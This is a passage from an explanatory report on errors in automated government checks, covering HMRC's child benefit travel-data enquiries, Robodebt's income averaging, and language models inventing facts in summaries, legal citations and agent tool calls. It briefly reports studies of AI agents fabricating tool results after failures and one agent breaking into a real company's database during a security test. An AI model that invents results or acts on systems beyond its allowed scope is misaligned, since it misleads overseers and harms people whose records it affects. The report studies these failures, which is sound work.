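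HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining claimants, suspending their payments immediately, and found 61% of them ineligible. Its other child benefit enquiries find fraud or error about half the time. HMRC estimated that the pilot prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that a full programme would return £14 for each pound spent. It also thought the 61% rate supported suspending payments at once, but 1,411 eligible claimants lost their payments too.

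HMRC made two deliberate changes before the full rollout and missed a third. In May 2025 a workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. In *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026), a Treasury minister, told Parliament that HMRC had removed the check to streamline the process. Both explanations may be true, but the staffing explanation is more useful to anyone designing a safeguard that depends on skilled people.

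The workshop also introduced a 14-page form with 73 questions for people who had travelled to other European countries. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed the risk of either change.

The pilot had searched for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout searched the previous five years. HMRC did not notice this change in the data until after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. The longer period made the search more likely to pick up old absences unrelated to the claim, and some of the flagged families had been abroad before the child was born.

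Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments in every case. It told the National Audit Office that staff, not an automated system, made these decisions. But without the PAYE check, those staff had little evidence of where a family lived apart from the match itself. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes how the news site and the Guardian exposed the use of bookings for flights that families never took.

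HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October. It ran a simpler PAYE check on the open cases, restored 5,327 payments as a result, and let other claimants confirm by telephone that they were eligible. The table gives the outcomes as of April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
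| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Of the rollout cases, 59% were eligible or were removed through the PAYE check. The National Audit Office's press summary gives a lower count of "over 8000" eligible claimants, which appears to leave out the 5,327. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gives a higher interim total that HMRC later corrected. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC had mistakenly included cases that it assessed but never opened. The latest figures come from Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks. By late July, HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300, or 39%, ineligible.

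The monthly figures in the same letter show that early error rates can be misleading. At the end of December, HMRC had closed 13,800 cases and found only 8% of the claimants ineligible. By the end of February the figure was 41%, so the apparent error rate had fallen. Eligible families had good reason to reply quickly, and HMRC settled most of the ineligible cases in January and February. In Texas, by contrast, the count of wrongly flagged voters rose as officials checked more records.

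The final 39% may be somewhat too high. HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond, so those counted as ineligible can include eligible families who never saw the letter or could not gather the documents. By the end of April, about 300 claimants had got HMRC to reverse its decision or were waiting for it to reconsider.

The inference failed most clearly in Northern Ireland. People there often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records them, so accurate flight records could still wrongly suggest that they had not come back. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere in the UK.

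### Why the pilot and the rollout are hard to compare

The programme's success rates of 61% in the pilot and 38% in the rollout have different denominators, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of dropping the PAYE check. The pilot figure excludes people whom the PAYE check had already cleared, while the rollout figure includes such people. For a fairer comparison, the National Audit Office counted all the matches investigated in each stage, which gives 54% for the pilot and 38% for the rollout. Leaving out the PAYE cases and the unsettled cases from both stages gives 61% and 51%.

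The remaining gap has several possible causes. The rollout's PAYE check was less rigorous and tended to favour the claimant, so it may have cleared some people whom the pilot's staff would have investigated. HMRC attributes the difference mainly to its decision to accept confirmation by telephone, which probably lowered the standard of proof. The five-year search may also have brought in weaker matches. HMRC made all these changes at once, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. If it had kept the old process for a random tenth of the cases, it could have compared the two directly.

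The PAYE check would not have been enough on its own. The simplified version cleared 5,327 families, or 38% of the 14,156 who were eligible or came out through that check. It probably would have cleared more if HMRC had run it first, since some employed claimants had already proved their eligibility by other means. But PAYE does not cover the self-employed and can confirm little about a parent who has no job, so many eligible families would have remained on the list.

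### How most flags can be wrong when few families are affected

Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that its enquiries would affect less than 1% of eligible child benefit recipients. The estimate was probably correct, but it gave little idea of how reliable a flag would be.

HMRC has not published how many families the Home Office screened. If it screened all 6.9 million, the 14,400 eligible families who lost their payments would be about 0.2% of the total. But the screening correctly flagged only 9,300 families, so 61% of the settled flags were wrong.

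The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Let p be the share of families who are ineligible, s the chance that the screening flags an ineligible family, and f the chance that it flags an eligible one. The share of flags that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

In the rollout, under the same assumption, ps is about 0.13% and (1 − p)f is about 0.21%, so 39% of flags are correct. When p is small, even a tiny f can produce more wrong flags than right ones, because f applies to millions of eligible families.

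The true number of families screened was probably lower. The pilot found a match for 2.1% of its random sample, and HMRC said the rate was similar in the rollout. At that rate, the 40,537 matches the Home Office returned would imply about 1.9 million families, and the 14,400 wrong flags would be 0.8% of them. HMRC also put off many of the 40,537 matches without opening an enquiry. If these were wrong as often as the ones it investigated, the rate of wrong flags would be about 1.2%. None of these assumptions affects the share of investigated flags that were wrong, which is 61%.

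The share of correct flags can also fall as the same screening removes ineligible families. If HMRC repeated it a year later, after removing four-fifths of the ineligible families, and everyone else travelled as before, it would correctly flag about 1,860 families and wrongly flag 14,400 again. Only 11% of the flags would be right. Marks says HMRC is planning steps to avoid investigating people again for a risk it has already checked, which would remove many of these repeat errors.

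### The redesigned checks and the savings

HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It now asks for evidence first and suspends payments only if a claimant does not reply within a month. Staff check PAYE before they contact anyone. The Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its search. HMRC removes Northern Ireland residents who left through the Republic of Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. These checks address specific reasons why an eligible family might have no recorded return, so they should reduce f without missing many people who have emigrated.

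The early results are better but uncertain. By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, almost half of which were ineligible. Because the figure for the first rollout changed so much, 650 cases out of 4,100 are too few to predict the final rate.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected for the year. The £60 million comes to about £6,300 per ineligible claim, or four and a half years of payments for one child, so it presumably includes money HMRC would otherwise have paid in later years. HMRC originally projected savings of £366 million over five years. It now expects less and is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference. A longer period would bring back one source of weak matches, although HMRC says it will exclude absences that ended before the claim began.

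The savings are a good reason to keep using travel data. Most of the 9,300 ineligible claimants might have kept receiving money for years, and the National Audit Office told HMRC to keep trying new methods despite the episode. But the savings came from finding ineligible families, which HMRC could have done without stopping everyone's payments first. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier, and it announced a second parliamentary inquiry.

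### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme usually matched the right person to the right income, but still produced debts that people did not owe. Centrelink, the government's benefits agency, pays working-age benefits every fortnight and reduces them according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office held yearly totals of each person's earnings from each employer. Robodebt compared the tax office's figure with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink, and if the tax figure was higher, it treated the difference as a possible overpayment.

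Centrelink had compared these records for years. Before Robodebt, staff generally treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate and tried to get payslips before working out whether there was a debt. Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016, passed that work to the recipient. Centrelink wrote to people asking them to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure, sometimes for a job they had left five years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the software divided the earnings equally among the fortnights in the employment period on the tax record. Employers often gave that period as the full financial year, even for someone who had worked only part of it.

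Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

A simplified version of the benefit rules shows how this becomes a debt. Suppose the full payment is A$550 a fortnight, and each dollar earned above A$100 reduces it by 50 cents. She was entitled to the full payment for each of her 13 fortnights out of work, or A$7,150 in total. With imaginary earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight, or A$1,300 in total. The software calculates the difference, A$5,850, as a debt, although she owes nothing.

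Another woman might earn a steady A$1,000 a fortnight all year, claim for the same 13 fortnights and report no earnings. She really would owe A$5,850. Both women would have the same total on their tax records, so, as with the two green card holders whose Social Security records were identical, telling them apart requires a second source, in this case payslips, bank statements or the employer.

Averaging sometimes favours the recipient. Someone who alternates between earning A$0 and A$200 a fortnight should get A$550 and then A$500 under these rules, but with average earnings of A$100 they would appear entitled to A$550 both times, which is A$50 too much over the two fortnights. The large errors count against recipients, and they fall on people who move between full-time work and unemployment, a common reason for claiming benefits.

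Deanna Amato, a council worker in Melbourne, learned of her alleged debt of about A$2,750 when the government took her tax refund. Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address. After she sued, Centrelink obtained her actual earnings records and found that she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her averaged income was not a sufficient basis for the debt, and it stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

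The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that department lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with social security law. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have under-reported their earnings and owed money, but the government could not tell from the averages who had or by how much. It repaid the money and cancelled the outstanding debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

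Repayment could not undo some of the harm. The mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, told the inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after learning of their debts. Holmes was confident that theirs were not the only such deaths. By the inquiry's figures, the scheme also lost money, saving about A$406 million but costing about A$971 million to run and unwind.

Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay their staff, and since December 2020 Centrelink has used those reports to fill in recipients' earnings. It can compare what someone earned in a fortnight with what they reported for that fortnight, if the employer has entered the right pay period.

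## Facts invented by language models when they summarise a case

The flight lists that HMRC used and the tax totals behind Robodebt came from airlines and employers, although the agencies drew false conclusions from them. A language model, by contrast, can add a claim with no source to a file, such as the statement in the summary of Teresa Lund's case that she had moved abroad to live with her sister.

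### Why language models invent facts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the file, its instructions and the words it has written so far, and then picks one. The probability of a whole summary is the product of these steps:

P(summary | file) = P(w₁ | file) × P(w₂ | file, w₁) × P(w₃ | file, w₁, w₂) × …

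This formula doesn't test whether a sentence is true. The model is accurate when the true wording is also the likely wording, as it usually is when the file contains the facts. Errors are more likely where the file has a gap. Suppose the model has written "Lund left the country in June and". To use invented percentages, it might give a 50% chance to words that say the file records no return, 30% to "has not returned" and 20% to "now lives". If it picks "now lives", it has to finish the sentence with a place or a person, and the only candidate in the file is the sister from the old note. One poor choice early in a sentence can therefore lead to a fluent and specific falsehood. A developer could make the model always choose the most likely word, which would help here, but if the false wording were the most likely, the model would write it for every similar claimant.

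Training can make language models more likely to invent facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

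The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, then giving one point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If the model's confidence is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An agency that considers the harm of a wrongly stopped payment nine times as large as the benefit of one correct automatic answer should therefore want a threshold of about 90%.

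Kalai and colleagues also show that some facts are almost impossible to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This minimum applies to questions a model answers from memory, not to summaries, where the model has the document and could in principle copy from it.

A program that answers only from a fixed table and otherwise declines will never hallucinate. The social scientists Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart therefore go too far when they say in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that hallucination cannot be fixed. However, such a program could not summarise a file of letters and handwritten notes, and the models that can do so still make mistakes.

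### Claims that contradict the file and claims it does not support

Researchers who study summaries distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, as Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google called them in a 2020 paper. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. If Lund's file says she works part-time in a care home and the summary calls her unemployed, a reader can refute the summary by pointing to one line in the file. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor denies, such as the move to her sister's.

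Unsupported claims are harder to catch. To be sure that nothing in the file supports the claimed move, an official has to read all of it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The claim also fits the facts around it, since Lund did leave in June and does have a sister abroad. If the agency relies on the claim, Lund has to prove that the move did not happen.

Both kinds of error can arise whenever a model turns one text into another, but the typical errors differ by task. When a model shortens a text to summarise it, it can drop qualifications, so that "Her former landlord alleges that she sublet the flat" becomes "she sublet the flat". It may also add a reason that connects two facts, because people usually do so when they write summaries.

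Extracting fields means copying particular facts from letters and forms into a database. A model can contradict the file by entering the date of a letter as the date of departure. If the file gives no date of return but the database requires one, the model has no correct answer to enter and may invent a date. The database's design causes part of this problem, and a "not stated" option would remove that part.

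Speech recognition systems have invented text during silences. Allison Koenecke and colleagues, in *Careless Whisper* (2024), tested a 2023 version of OpenAI's Whisper and found that about 1% of its transcripts contained phrases or sentences nobody had spoken. This happened more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder, and who paused for longer. Newer systems may do much better, so the 1% figure is only of historical interest. Such errors are especially awkward in interviews, because a summary can match the transcript and still be false.

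When a language model is used for search, a program retrieves documents and the model writes an answer from them. If the program finds nothing relevant, the model may still produce an answer from patterns it learned in training. Court judgments are easy to imitate because their citations follow a fixed form, with two parties, a year and a court. An agent can also send the wrong query to a search tool, and this separate error can affect its later steps.

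### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In late February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused Kémy Adé permanent residence. Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University. IRCC wrote in its refusal letter that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience on which she had based her application.

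The letter described Adé's job as industrial electrical work, in which she supposedly wired control circuits, built panels for robots, and wrote and debugged programs. She had never done this work or mentioned it in her application. The Toronto Star first reported the case, and the Canadian lawyer Deidre Powell (2026) repeats its list of duties in *When AI gets it wrong*.

A disclaimer at the bottom of the letter made the case widely known. In it, IRCC said that it had used generative AI to help process the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to the Star's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The Star believed this was the first time the department had mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

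Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said that the AI had "hallucinated my client's job description" and that he would love to see what the officer saw. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) reports the department's reply that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in making it. That reply does not explain where the duties came from. Vukelic asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file. Powell's April column reports no new decision.

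AI may have invented the duties, but a mixed-up file would explain the facts at least as well. Slashdot's headline and the article in Policy Options both treat the AI explanation as established. A model that summarises letters about immunology may exaggerate or misread them, but changing the subject to electrical work would be unusual. If the officer or the software had opened another applicant's documents, the letter would have contained a coherent description of somebody else's job, as it did. A mix-up would also explain why the occupation code IRCC cited was completely different from the one Adé had used, as reported by Moving2Canada (2026), an advice site for immigrants.

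A third possibility is that somebody entered the wrong occupation code and the model then wrote out typical duties for that occupation. In that case, the model would have invented the duties because of a data entry mistake.

IRCC seems to mix up applicants' files, though the evidence is thin. Immergity Insights' *IRCC Used the Wrong File to Refuse My Application*, a blog post by an immigration adviser, relays an anonymous forum thread about a work permit refusal in April 2026. The applicant had waited nearly a year, and the officer's notes described another person. The adviser learned of the thread from a client.

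The distinction matters for preventing a repeat. If Adé's file was mixed up, the model may have summarised the wrong documents accurately, and checking the summary against those documents would have found no error. The department would have needed to check that the documents carried her application number. A log of what the model received and wrote would show which explanation is right. In either case, an officer who compared the duties in the letter with those in Adé's application would have seen the problem, so the verification described in the disclaimer either did not happen or did not include that comparison.

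### Why the department rates summaries as low risk

IRCC's statement that AI played no role in the decision can be consistent with the disclaimer, because the department does not count every use of AI as part of decision-making. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in the same month as the refusal, classes "creating summaries" and "producing documents" as low-risk, everyday administrative tasks outside decision-making. Tools that match data, spot anomalies or recommend options inform the decision and count as medium risk. No tool may refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

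That last rule protects applicants by allowing software to speed up an approval but leaving every refusal to an officer. It does not help an applicant if the officer refuses because of a false sentence in a summary, since the software has recommended nothing. Tusikov and Haggart make this objection in Policy Options, arguing that the line between low and medium risk is of little use if officers base their decisions on erroneous information from AI tools. Their objection holds whatever happened to Adé. Similarly, the one-page summary of Lund's file could settle her case even though an official made the decision. A false summary may even do more damage than a wrong recommendation, because an officer can more easily see that a recommendation is open to question.

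An earlier briefing note for ministers, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, said that the department did not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. By September 2025, the department was reporting that automation, including AI, helped officers by summarising information in complex cases, according to JURIST's *Canada dispatch* (2026). The report did not specify generative AI, so the two statements may not conflict. Summaries are most useful to officers in complex cases, but checking them for mistakes also means searching the most pages.

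### Legal authorities that did not exist

In Tasmania, the false material concerned the law and other people's cases. A court convicted Susan Neill-Fraser in 2010 of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, on their yacht off Hobart. She served 13 years in prison and was released on parole in October 2022. She has always said she is innocent, but her appeals have failed.

In December 2024 the Parole Board of Tasmania barred her from speaking "directly or indirectly with any media outlet" to claim innocence or wrongful conviction. The board said the condition protected Chappell's family and friends from further distress, according to AAP's *Media ban frustrates convicted murderer on parole*. The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal charity, challenged the condition in the state's Supreme Court in April 2025. A month later the board replaced the condition with a broader one that also covered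 statements through other people.

The challenge revealed that the board had relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary, Ben Hancock. The document cited cases that supposedly supported the restriction and examples of similar conditions elsewhere. The Queenslander's *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) reports that the court heard the cases did not exist and the examples were "AI hallucinations". The law centre was more cautious, calling the authorities "likely" AI-generated. The press accounts do not identify the tool or describe what Hancock asked it.

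The board withdrew the condition in August 2026. *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that on 15 September the state conceded that both versions were invalid and accepted that the board had relied on the document. The Point, an Australian news site, reports that Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the order invalid because it had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness, was legally unreasonable and created uncertainty.

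It is hard to tell how much the invented cases contributed to the board's decision. Denying Neill-Fraser a fair hearing and writing an unclear condition would have been legal problems even if every citation had been real. The wish to spare Chappell's family also came from the board, not a model. But Neill-Fraser's lawyer, Patrick Coleridge, told the court that the document "argued forcefully" for the condition, and a board has less reason to hesitate if it believes other authorities have lawfully done the same thing.

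For about 20 months, Neill-Fraser faced a possible return to prison if she told a journalist that she was innocent. SmarterArticles, citing the Guardian, reports that she could have had to serve seven years, and that time on parole does not count towards a sentence in Tasmania if the board revokes parole. Anyone with access to a legal database could have looked up the cases in minutes, but Neill-Fraser did not know which cases the document cited until a lawsuit revealed them.

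Tasmania's attorney-general, Guy Barnett, asked the board for an explanation and had the justice department remind its staff to follow the AI policy. The government then commissioned the consultancy KordaMentha to review the board. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) sets out the terms, which cover any instance of unreliable AI-generated material reaching the board. The review could therefore show whether Neill-Fraser's case was the only one. The terms do not allow the reviewer to decide whether any individual broke a professional duty. No findings had come out by early December 2026.

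A citation to a non-existent decision does not prove that a language model wrote it. In November 2026 a Canadian federal judge, Angus Grant, overturned a decision to strip a Hungarian man of refugee status. The tribunal that made the decision, the Refugee Protection Division, had quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" criminal harassment to be a serious non-political crime. The Federal Court had never said this. Whether harassment is such a crime was the main question in the case, because the Refugee Convention excludes people who have committed serious non-political crimes. Grant called the source a "phantom" decision and wrote that it was completely unclear how the quotation had come to exist.

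The case looks much like Tasmania's, but the man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, does not believe AI was involved. He thinks the tribunal was careless and misunderstood the large volume of case law the government had given it, according to Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*. The tribunal says it directs its members not to use AI in writing decisions. A member could have ignored that direction, but nothing in the public record suggests that a model was used.

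### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, a committee of local officials and emergency services, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The decision affected thousands of people and relied on advice from West Midlands Police. The force's evidence included a false search result about an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham, which had never taken place.

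Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee in early January 2026 that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from an ordinary web search. Within days he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying the false result had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that month.

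The invented match was only part of the case for the ban. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence, including its account of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, and concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for material that supported a ban. Officers are less likely to check a fixture list when a match fits what they already think. The force had also kept no reliable record of where the claim came from, so Guildford, its chief, gave Parliament the wrong source and did not correct it until about three months after the ban.

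### How often summaries are wrong

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested a language model that summarised transcripts of asylum interviews for the staff who decide claims. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed them from the trial. Fewer than half of the users who answered its survey said that the tool gave them the correct information.

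The 9% includes both summaries that were wrong and summaries whose claims a reader could not easily trace. A summary can also be inaccurate because it leaves something out, so the 9% is not a hallucination rate. If 9% of summaries are defective, 10,000 interviews would yield 900 defective summaries, and outside a trial somebody would have to find them. Checking a summary against a long transcript could easily take more than the 23 minutes that the tool saves.

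Tests on public documents cover many more models. Vectara, an American AI company, gives each model a document, tells it to write a summary using only that text, and has a second model judge whether the document supports the summary. In November 2025 it replaced its set of about 1,000 short texts with more than 7,700 articles, some very long, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. On the new set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest models, produced unsupported summaries 3.3% of the time. Several of the most capable models at the time did worse, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which both exceeded 10%.

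Those models are now about a year old or older, and those that agencies can buy in late 2026 may have quite different rates. The results still give reason not to assume that the model with the best scores in mathematics or programming will also write the most faithful summary. Vectara suggested that models trained to reason at length may add their own conclusions.

The test's design limits what an agency can learn from the rates it produces. Published articles are mostly complete and well edited, while a benefits file has gaps, duplicates and contradictions, and models tend to invent facts where there are gaps. The test also does not penalise a summary for omitting an important fact. A summary of Lund's file that mentioned her departure but not the funeral could pass as fully supported and still mislead the official.

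The judging model makes mistakes too, and they distort the measured rate more as the true rate falls. If 2% of summaries are unsupported, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the supported ones, the measured rate will be 1.8% + 2.9% = 4.7%, more than twice the true rate.

Even a low error rate, accurately measured, can leave many people with a false statement in their file. An agency that summarises 200,000 cases a year with a 3% error rate will produce 6,000 flawed summaries. Many of the errors will be harmless, such as a wrong job title in a case where the person's job is irrelevant. If one in twenty of the flawed summaries misstates a fact that decides the case, 300 people a year are at risk of a wrong decision.

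The number grows if the software writes several summaries for each case, such as one for every letter and interview. If each summary has the same chance r of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a file with n summaries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Error rate per summary | 1 summary | 5 summaries | 20 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 3% | 3% | 14% | 46% |
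| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |

Errors probably cluster in files that are long, badly scanned or full of gaps, so fewer files would contain an error than the table suggests, but those files would contain more of them. An asylum seeker who spoke through an interpreter and has lived in four countries could face a much higher error rate than average, while a claimant with one job and one address could face almost none. An agency can check this by measuring the rate separately for its hardest files.

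A fair comparison would also need the error rate of officials who write summaries by hand. They misread files too, and if Ivanyi is right about the phantom quotation, one of them invented a court ruling without using AI. Neither the Home Office's 9% nor Vectara's rates come with a human error rate, so they can't show whether a model makes an agency's files more or less accurate.

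## How agents turn one error into a chain of actions

A false sentence in a language model's summary has no effect until an official reads it, but an agent can act on a false sentence before anyone reads it. The agent may use the sentence to choose its next database query, then use the result to choose the following step.

### Lund's claim in the agent loop

The language model in an agent only writes tool calls as text. An ordinary program, known as a harness, reads that text, runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input.

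Suppose the benefits agency tells an agent to check whether Teresa Lund still meets the income and residence conditions and to update her case. One run might go as follows.

1. The model writes a plan to check her wages, check her travel and then decide.
2. It calls the earnings tool with her national number and the month of July. The harness returns 1,450 from a care home, which is under the limit of 2,000.
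3. It turns to the travel tool. Without Lund's passport number, the model has to search by name and date of birth, and it gets two people. It picks the Teresa Lund who left in March.
4. The harness returns that woman's record, which shows five months abroad. The model compares this with the limit of 60 days and concludes that the claimant has broken the residence condition.
5. It writes "abroad since March" in the case notes and sends a stop instruction to the payment system.
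6. It drafts the letter.

The agent chose the wrong person only in step 3. The later steps follow from that choice, so an official who checked the day count or the wording of the letter would find nothing wrong. The agent had evidence against its conclusion, because a care home had paid Lund for work in July, when she was supposedly abroad. But its plan treated wages and travel as separate questions and included no step to compare them.

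### How a tool call goes wrong

The query in step 4 was valid, so there was no reason for the harness or the travel database to reject it, and the database returned an accurate record. Real agents have made this kind of mistake. In a security test that Fortune (2026) describes, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the database of a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

If the travel tool had accepted only passport numbers, the model might have invented one. The tool would then have returned nothing or, if the number happened to belong to someone, a stranger's journeys. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, records a mild case from the company's own work. In a few instances, the model replaced the web address of an internal resource with a nearly identical one with the wrong ending.

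A query can also fail, and the model may make up a plausible result. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* with questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced the model to call the tool and rigged every tool to return nothing usable. When the prompt told it to base its answer on the tool's result, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, gave an unsupported value or a false excuse in 14.1% of cases.

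Nearly all the difference came from how the tool reported the failure. When the tool returned an error, such as a timeout, the model acknowledged the failure every time. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blanked out, the model gave an unsupported value or a false excuse in 45.3% of cases. The rate was 23.3% when the tool returned garbled values and 3.5% when its reply was cut off. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) found something similar in simulated customer service for a shop. A false status could lead the agent to take an action that changed records, while a call that openly failed more often led it to go back and check.

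For Lund, the dangerous reply from the travel database is therefore an empty list marked "ok", which a model can read as proof that she never came home. An empty list can also be correct, since some travellers have not returned. The tool's developers can remove the ambiguity by making it return one code for "searched and found nothing" and another for "could not search".

### What one wrong argument does to the result

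Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often a single wrong argument spoils the final result. The tasks used simulated calendars, weather services and medical records. In each test run, Gurram's software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London or another patient's identifier. The agent then continued with the result of the altered call. Gurram paired each test run with one in which the same model did the same task without interference, giving 1,085 pairs across seven models.

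A program then scored each run by checking which tools the agent had called and with which arguments, what had changed in the simulated records, and whether the right query supported the values in the answer.

| Pairs of runs | Number | Wrong without the change | Wrong with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Calls ran without errors in the altered run | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |
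| Agent ran no tool in either run | 351 | 100% | 100% |

The overall rise of 22 percentage points in the error rate understates the effect of a wrong argument that reaches a database. In about a third of the pairs, the agent never ran a tool, so there was no call to alter and the result was wrong either way. In the pairs where the calls ran cleanly, the error rate rose by almost 45 points. That figure is descriptive, because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the change, and agents whose calls run cleanly may differ in other ways.

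Agents seldom recovered from an error. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 did so because the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In another 39, the agent declined to complete the task. Gurram rightly counts these refusals as failures, but a benefits agency would much prefer them, because an agent that declines does not stop anyone's payment.

The wrong argument raised error rates by 25 to 36 points in five of the seven models. The other two seemed almost unaffected because they rarely used tools successfully. Gemini 2.0 Flash got about 95% of its tasks wrong with or without the change, because it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote calls that failed the format check or never ran.

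The experiment may overstate how easily agents recover from their own mistakes. Gurram changed the argument after the model had written it, so the agent could still notice that it had asked about London and received Manchester. If an agent itself swaps two digits in Lund's number, its memory will contain the wrong number too, and the result will match the request.

The error rates don't predict how often a benefits agent would fail. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, the tools were simulated, and each model did each task only once under each condition. The prompt also omitted the format each tool expected. When Gurram added the formats, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without interference rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The difference between paired runs is more informative than either error rate, because both runs lacked the formats. Even that difference depends on careful scoring. When a panel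 of language models scored the same runs, the measured rise was only 2.5 points.

### Results without a query

Gurram also counted runs in which the agent reported a tool's result when no tool had returned anything. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and one small open model to 42.5% for another small open model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are minimums, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that language models flagged as fabricated.

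The harness caused much of the problem because it ended a run at the first line that began "Final Answer", even if the model had written a tool call just above it. In Lund's case, the model might write a request for her July wages and then, without waiting, a final answer that she earned 2,350. The harness would accept the answer and never run the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model obtained no tool output. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

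A developer can fix this without changing the model. The harness can stop the model after each tool call, or reject any answer that follows a call the harness has not run. The same model can behave very differently in another vendor's software, so an agency that buys an agent needs to test the whole product.

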